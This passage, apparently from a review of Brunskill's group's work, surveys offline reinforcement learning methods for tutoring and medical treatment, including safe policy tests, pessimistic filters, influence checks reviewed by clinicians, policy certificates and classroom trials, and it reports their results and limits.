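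Thomas and colleagues reply in the 2015 paper that machine learning commonly makes this assumption, and that any method that uses past data to predict the future needs some version of it. They advise users to describe the problem so that its rules stay as stable as possible. They add that advertisers often retrain their policies every day to keep up with change. That works when results arrive within hours, but a school that gets its results once a year, or a hospital waiting to see which patients survive, can't adjust its policy so quickly. Thomas and colleagues also don't offer a way to measure how far the stated probability might be off.

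Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. Each run has its own error probability δ, so ten independent runs at δ = 0.05 have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one bad policy. Someone who gets "No Solution Found", changes a setting and retries on the same test records faces a similar problem, because the test no longer involves a single candidate chosen in advance.

The guarantee also depends on the assumptions behind the estimate. If the analyst has the behavior policy's probabilities wrong, or an unmeasured confounder influenced the treatments, the lower bound can be too high even with a cautious formula.

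### Pessimism where data are thin

The safe improvement test checks a policy after the search, while pessimistic methods change the search itself to avoid actions on which the records contain little data.

A learning algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose ten rarely used treatments each succeed half the time, and the records contain two patients for each. There is a 94% chance that at least one treatment succeeded in both of its patients and so appears to work every time. In a problem with more steps, the error spreads to earlier steps because the algorithm uses the estimated value of the next situation to value the present one.

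Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, a collaboration between Stanford and Microsoft Research, set a minimum amount of data. Let μ̂(s, a) be the estimated share of the records in which action *a* occurs in state *s*. The filter ζ(s, a) equals 1 if that share is at least a threshold *b*, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm repeatedly fits the value estimate q̂ to the target

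r + γ max ζ(s′, a′) q̂(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over actions a′ in the next state s′. Rewards are scaled so that no value is below zero, which means that the filter gives every thinly covered action the worst possible value. In the example, a threshold equivalent to 20 patients would rule out all ten treatments.

Some earlier methods checked only how often an action occurred within a state. If a state appears once in the records, its recorded action has an estimated probability of 100% and passes that check. Liu and colleagues count how often the state and action occur together, so this action fails their check.

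Their guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that seldom leaves the well-covered part of the records. Under the paper's assumptions, the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so quadrupling the records halves it. The records only have to cover a good policy, whereas older analyses required them to cover every policy the algorithm might consider, including bad ones that no doctor would use.

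However, the algorithm can't discover the value of something rarely tried. If doctors gave an excellent treatment to only a handful of patients, the filter treats it as worthless. Lowering *b* admits more treatments, but the error bound grows in proportion to 1/b. If *b* is too high, the filter removes nearly everything and the algorithm learns nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest checking how often the learned policy's actions pass the filter, and lowering *b* if they rarely do.

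They tested the method on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task, with 10,000 recorded steps and behavior policies that acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. It was the only pessimistic method tested that always beat both imitation of the behavior policy and ordinary Q-learning from the records. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an existing method called BCQ learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. Adding a filter that excluded the rarest 2% of states prevented this.

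The CartPole results use the best of several thresholds for each method, but someone with only hospital records couldn't tell which threshold is best. Liu and colleagues caution that no offline algorithm available at the time performed consistently across runs, stopped reliably once it had found a good policy, or gave a precise confidence interval for its performance.

### Choosing the algorithm and its settings

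*Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), by Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, from Brunskill's Stanford group, shows how much an algorithm's settings matter. With records of 1,000 patients from a sepsis simulator, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues produced policies worth from about −12 to −3, depending on its settings.

A common approach is to train each version on one part of the records and estimate the value of the resulting policy on the rest. With few records, the result can depend on the split. Suppose only four of 200 patients had a good outcome. If the analyst splits the records in half at random, there is about a 12% chance that all four land in the same half. Then either the algorithms have no good outcomes to learn from, or the evaluation has none to help identify a good policy.

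Nie and colleagues therefore repeat the split *K* times. Each combination of algorithm and settings, *A*, gets the average score

(1/K) Σ V̂( A(train_k); valid_k ),

where A(train_k) is the policy learned from the training half of split *k*, and V̂ estimates its value on the other half. The combination with the highest average then learns a final policy from all the records. Nothing goes to waste, which matters when there are only a few hundred patients.

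They prove that in some problems a single split has a substantial chance of picking the wrong algorithm, while the average over many splits picks the right one almost surely. The proof relies on a constructed example, so it doesn't show that averaging always works. In their experiments with simulated health care, teaching and robots, the procedure produced better final policies than the alternatives they tried.

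Averaging over repeated splits takes a lot of computation. In one sepsis experiment with 540 combinations, ten splits would require 5,400 training runs. Averaging also can't remove an error that the value estimator makes on every split, such as a bias toward short sessions. The final policy learns from every record, so none remain for a safety test unless the hospital sets some aside before the first split.

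Most progress on learning algorithms comes from problems where this difficulty doesn't arise. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) describes a method from ETH Zurich that rewards a policy for high estimated value and penalizes it for straying from the recorded actions. The method averaged 74.8 across ten groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. The team trained the policies only on records, but it chose the method's design by running about 600 configurations in the simulator, then used the simulator again to tune two settings for each group of tasks.

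The method also led on 40 tasks that weren't used for tuning, scoring 74.1 against 54.2. But it is sensitive to its settings. In a test on six tasks, changing only how it combined its four value estimates during training cut the average score from 63.7 to 4.2. This sensitivity is a problem for hospitals, which can't run 600 treatment policies on patients to find out which settings work.

In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) address part of the problem with a method that uses only held-out records to choose among several estimates of one policy's value function. If a value function is correct, the value now equals, on average, the next reward plus the value of the next situation. Averaging the squared gap between the two sides over the records is the obvious check, but it is unreliable because random variation in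 rewards and next situations also adds to the squared gap.

Suppose a student is equally likely to get an easy problem next, which she will solve, or a hard one, which she won't. The correct value is 0.5 beforehand, then 1 or 0 once the problem appears. A wrong function that stays at 0.5 until she answers has the same average squared gap, because its gap of 0.5 occurs when she answers instead of when the problem appears. Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each gap by the difference between two candidate functions before averaging. In this example, that gives a score of zero only to the correct function. The full method compares every pair of candidates, subtracts a penalty that limits the influence of bad ones, and picks the function whose worst score is lowest.

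On the main set of Hopper problems, the average error in the policy's value was 1.78, compared with 2.46 for the better version of the closest competing method and 6.75 for the squared gap. On DeepOPE, a broader benchmark with 220 cases, the method had no advantage over that competitor (0.599 against 0.587). The DeepOPE errors are fractions of the distance between the best and worst policies in each environment. An average error of 0.6 could easily reverse the order of two policies, unless the errors for both were in the same direction.

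## Human review and tests in classrooms and clinics

A policy can pass a safe improvement test because of a wrong blood pressure reading or a poor model of how students learn. Calculation alone may miss such faults, so Brunskill and her co-authors have developed methods in which people check influential records, take over from a policy that may be performing badly, or invent better actions.

### Checking the records that matter most

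A hospital data set can contain thousands of treatment decisions, far too many for a doctor to review. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the few on which an estimate depends most. The team came from Harvard, Stanford and MIT. They define the influence of record *j* as the change in the estimated value when that record is removed:

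I_j = V̂₋ⱼ − V̂.

For ordinary importance sampling with *n* records, this equals (V̂ − ρ_j G_j) / (n − 1). In the earlier example with 100 students, 17 successes among those who got hints gave an estimate of 0.85. Removing one of those successes lowers the estimate by about 0.042, or 4.9%. In the ten-decision example, a single matching record among 10,000 produced an estimate of 977. Removing that student's record lowers the estimate to zero.

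The team's main experiments used a form of fitted Q evaluation that values each situation by averaging over similar recorded ones. Removing one treatment decision from an average of N decisions changes that average by

(q̂ − (r_j + γ q̂′_j)) / (N − 1),

where q̂ is the average, r_j is the reward that followed decision *j*, and q̂′_j is the estimated value of what came next. The change then spreads to earlier situations whose values depend on this one. Gottesman and colleagues derived exact formulas for both effects, so the computer doesn't have to repeat the evaluation thousands of times.

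If no record moves the estimate by more than a chosen limit (5% in their experiments), the estimate passes the check. Otherwise an expert judges whether the influential records are typical. If one is an error or an outlier, the analyst can reject the estimate, remove the record and recompute, or limit the conclusion to patients whose estimates don't depend on it. The analyst doesn't need an expert when an influential record leads to a situation where no similar patient received the treatment that the new policy would choose, because the records then can't be used to evaluate the policy.

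The team first tried this on a simulator of tumor growth, with a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months and then none for 15 months. With enough simulated patients, no record exceeded the limit and the estimate was within 1% of the true value. With fewer patients, the method flagged a sequence that ended in a gap in the records, and the estimate was off by 38%. In two other cases, a person would have to judge the flagged records. The estimate was off by 8% in the case where they looked typical and by 23% in the case where they were extreme outliers. No doctor took part in this test, so the team had to infer what one would have concluded.

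A doctor did take part in the next one, on intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar recorded situations, choosing among 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The team evaluated it on the records of 346 patients, with 6,863 treatment decisions. Only six exceeded the limit. An intensive care specialist who was collaborating on the project examined them, and the paper describes the verdict on two:

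- **A sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody treated.** This one record had a 29% influence on the estimate. The patient was alert and had normal urine output, and the readings before and after were stable. The specialist concluded that the reading was an error or a brief, harmless dip. The team replaced it with the patient's last normal value.
- **A patient who deteriorated but got no treatment until the next time step.** The specialist attributed this to a wrong time stamp. The team moved two fluid treatments one step earlier.

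After each correction, the record no longer exceeded the limit, but that doesn't show the new estimate was more accurate. The judgment of one specialist from within the project is also weak evidence that other doctors would agree. The test would have been stronger with a second reviewer who didn't know which way each correction would move the estimate.

The method can also miss errors that many records share. If a hospital's clock were wrong for every patient, removing any one record would barely change the estimate, so the method might not flag any. It could miss an unmeasured confounder that affects most patients for the same reason. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate can fail in ways their check doesn't detect, and they present the check as an addition to confidence intervals.

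### A warning before each use

Some algorithms keep learning while they treat patients or teach students. Their performance can drop sharply when they try something new. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, from Carnegie Mellon, Google and Stanford, propose that such an algorithm should issue two figures before each patient or student. One is a confidence interval for the current policy's value. The other, ε_k, limits how far that policy can be from the best one:

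V* − V^π_k ≤ ε_k.

V* is the value of the best possible policy, and π_k is the policy about to be used for person *k*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certificate the algorithm ever issues is correct.

The algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of the best policy's value and a pessimistic estimate of the current policy's value. Suppose these are success rates of 0.80 and 0.65 for a tutor. The certificate is the difference, 0.15, so a teacher who will tolerate a shortfall of at most 0.10 would take over. But if the old tutor's success rate was 0.60, the new policy is already better than the old tutor. The teacher needs both estimates, a sensible limit on the certificate, and a better alternative to use when the certificate exceeds that limit.

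An algorithm could satisfy the definition by always issuing a uselessly large certificate, so Dann and colleagues also require a bound on how often certificates can be large, or on their sum. For problems with *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps, the number of sessions with a certificate above a small ε grows roughly in proportion to SAH²/ε². Halving ε, the tolerated shortfall, therefore roughly quadruples that number.

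The main paper's experiment simulated a problem with ten states, 40 actions and five steps. Halfway through four million sessions, the team changed the mix of simulated customers. The policy's performance dropped and the certificates rose, with a correlation of 0.94 between the certificates and the true shortfall. No hospital has four million similar patients, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to step in. The method can warn that unfamiliar patients are arriving, but its guarantee holds only if each kind of patient keeps responding the same way.

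*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate falls below a set tolerance, and collecting more data until then. In medicine, collecting that data could mean trying uncertain treatments on patients, so the certificate doesn't remove the need for a safe way to learn.

### Asking people for better actions

A tutor that can choose only among four poor hints will teach poorly even with the best possible policy. Someone has to write a better hint, but a large course may have hundreds of places where one could go. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a collaboration between the University of Washington, the company Enlearn and Carnegie Mellon, give each situation *s* a score:

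score(s) = (V_max(s) − V̂(s)) / (n + 2).

V_max(s) is the highest value that a new action could achieve in state *s*, V̂(s) is an optimistic estimate of the value with the existing actions, and *n* is the number of existing actions. The method requests a new action in the state with the highest score.

Suppose the reward is 1 for solving a problem. The first problem has two hints and an estimated success rate of 0.9, so its score is 0.1/4 = 0.025. The second has four hints and an estimated success rate of 0.4, so its score is 0.6/6 = 0.1, and a teacher should write the next hint for the second problem. The score is divided by n + 2 because the chance that another hint will beat all the earlier ones falls as hints are added. The estimate V̂ is optimistic so that the system tries the existing hints before requesting more.

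Mandel and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, one with more than a million possible actions per situation. It earned more reward than a method that asked the simulated expert for actions in randomly chosen situations. It did well even when the expert was more likely to suggest bad actions than good ones, because the learning algorithm kept the rare good suggestions and dropped the rest. In a real classroom, the algorithm would identify bad hints by giving them to students, so a teacher would have to screen suggestions first. The study involved no real teachers.

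Brunskill's research statement describes a related way to decide when to ask for help. If an algorithm can predict the best performance possible with its current actions, an expert can judge whether to keep improving the policy or change the system. For some simple problems, the algorithm can make this prediction before it has enough data to find the best policy.

### From simulated students to real ones

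Researchers often test a teaching policy on simulated students before a classroom trial. This test can be misleading if the students are simulated with the same model that produced the policy. If the model wrongly assumes that one worked example is enough to teach a skill, the policy will give one example and move on, and the simulated students will do very well.

*Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, proposes testing each policy on several models of students. The results form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. Suppose a new policy scores 9 under the model that produced it but 5 under two others, while the current policy scores 6 under all three. The 9 then probably reflects the first model's assumptions. A policy that scores highest under every model is a better candidate for a trial.

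The idea came partly from a disappointing trial of a fractions tutor. A single student model had predicted that an adaptive policy would beat the standard one, but the trial found no significant difference. The team later used the matrix to choose a simpler policy that several models favored, but that policy did not significantly beat the standard one in a trial either. Afterward, the team found that the new students differed from those whose records it had used to fit the models, and that the problems came in a different order. All the models shared these weaknesses, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

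### When learned teaching sequences help

A 2019 review on Brunskill's publication list covers 36 studies that tested learned teaching sequences against other sequences with real students. In 21 of them, a learned policy did significantly better than every alternative tested, often by 0.8 standard deviations or more. Ten studies found no significant difference, and in one a simpler policy did better. The other four had mixed results or found a benefit only for weaker students.

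The success rate depended heavily on what the policy had to arrange. Learned policies did better in 11 of 14 studies of separate facts, such as foreign vocabulary, where the main decision is when to repeat a word. These policies built on psychologists' models of forgetting, a subject studied for over a century. When the policy chose the type of activity, such as whether to show a worked example or set a problem, four of ten studies found an overall benefit and four found a benefit for weaker students. No study found a clear benefit when topics built on each other, as they do in fractions. A policy then has to account for much of what a student has already done, and researchers rarely have enough data to learn such a policy.

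The overall success rate also overstates the policies' success because many studies compared them with weak alternatives. Among the 24 studies that found a benefit overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the policy only with random order or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. Only 35% of the studies without such a benefit relied on comparisons this weak. Classroom studies had a lower success rate than the full set, with only three of 15 finding a significant overall benefit. The Refraction work differs from most of this evidence because it rewarded progress through the game instead of learning.

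The review describes a 1972 study in which the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught students German vocabulary. Compared with students given random words, those who chose their own did 53% better and those taught by a learned policy did 108% better. Atkinson still thought that learners' judgment should have some influence on the decisions.

Several studies found larger benefits for weaker students, who have more room to improve. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2024), also from Brunskill's group, found that students with the lowest pretest scores benefited most. Brunskill notes that tutoring software that relies on a model of the typical student can instead give some students too little support.

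### Tutors that use language models

The group has also studied whether changing the form of practice helps. In a study where people could practice as much as they liked, those who used a chatbot remembered about half a standard deviation more facts than those who used flashcards. According to Brunskill, the same algorithm chose the order of the facts in both cases, so the benefit came from the conversation.

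Language models make much freer conversations possible, but the reply a student likes best may be the full answer, which leaves the student nothing to work out. In a workshop paper on Brunskill's list, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a tutor for the outcome of the whole conversation. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2025), also from the group, reports that offering students a language-model chat in a very large programming course reduced engagement, though the chat may have improved exam results for those who used it. The exam finding is less certain because students chose whether to use the chat.

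*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of learned sequencing by researchers outside the group, at the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. The team randomly assigned each student either to a fixed series of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of each problem.

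The algorithm estimates three things about each student: starting performance, the highest level the student could reach with practice, and learning speed. A language model helps by judging how many serious attempts a student made and whether the chat showed an effort to understand or only requests for the answer. The algorithm then simulates many series of problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, and gives the student the first problem in that series. After each problem, it updates its estimates and plans again.

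On a final written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the program that wasn't comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. A 95% interval estimated only from the number of students runs from about 0.01 to 0.29, so the true benefit could be very small or about twice the estimate.

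Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates". That conversion deserves little weight, since it implies that reordering practice problems was worth more than the five-month course itself. Their analysis suggests that the adaptive sequence helped by keeping students more engaged.

This trial avoids two weaknesses that the 2019 review identified. It compared the algorithm with a sensible fixed sequence instead of a random one, and it measured learning with an exam. The course fixed the order of topics, so the algorithm chose only among four levels of difficulty. The result therefore supports adaptive practice within a topic, but it doesn't show that algorithms can choose the next topic well, and their record at that is poor.

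### What has reached patients

The group's evidence on medical treatment is at an earlier stage than its evidence on teaching. The table shows how the group and its collaborators have tested or applied their methods for choosing and evaluating treatments.

| Treatment | Evidence | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin before meals | Simulator | Thomas and colleagues |
| Antibiotics for sepsis | Simulator | Namkoong and colleagues |
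| Chemotherapy | Simulator | Gottesman and colleagues |
| Fluids and vasopressors for low blood pressure | Hospital records | Gottesman and colleagues |
| Potassium through a drip | Hospital records | Mandyam and colleagues |
| Choice of HIV treatment | Past patient data | Brunskill |

None of this work used a learned policy to treat a patient. In the studies of hospital records, doctors had made every treatment decision before the research began.

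The insulin method has received the most public attention. It was tested on a simulator that Brunskill describes as approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but that approval does not extend to dosing methods tested on it. Stanford News reported in 2019 that the method was not ready for people. No later title on Brunskill's publication list describes a human trial of it, although another team could have run one.

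Reinforcement learning has reached patients elsewhere, mostly through their phones. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 on clinical trials where these algorithms personalized health support in daily life. A typical decision is whether to send someone a notification, given their heart rate or how stressed they feel. The algorithm learns while people use it, so it depends less on old records than the methods in the table do.

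A badly timed message does much less harm than a wrong dose of insulin, which makes learning by trial and error easier to justify. But people who get too many unhelpful messages may delete the app. Gazi and colleagues also warn that patients and technology can change within a few years, so data from one trial may not apply to the next. They recommend that people review the data between trials and revise the algorithm before using it again.
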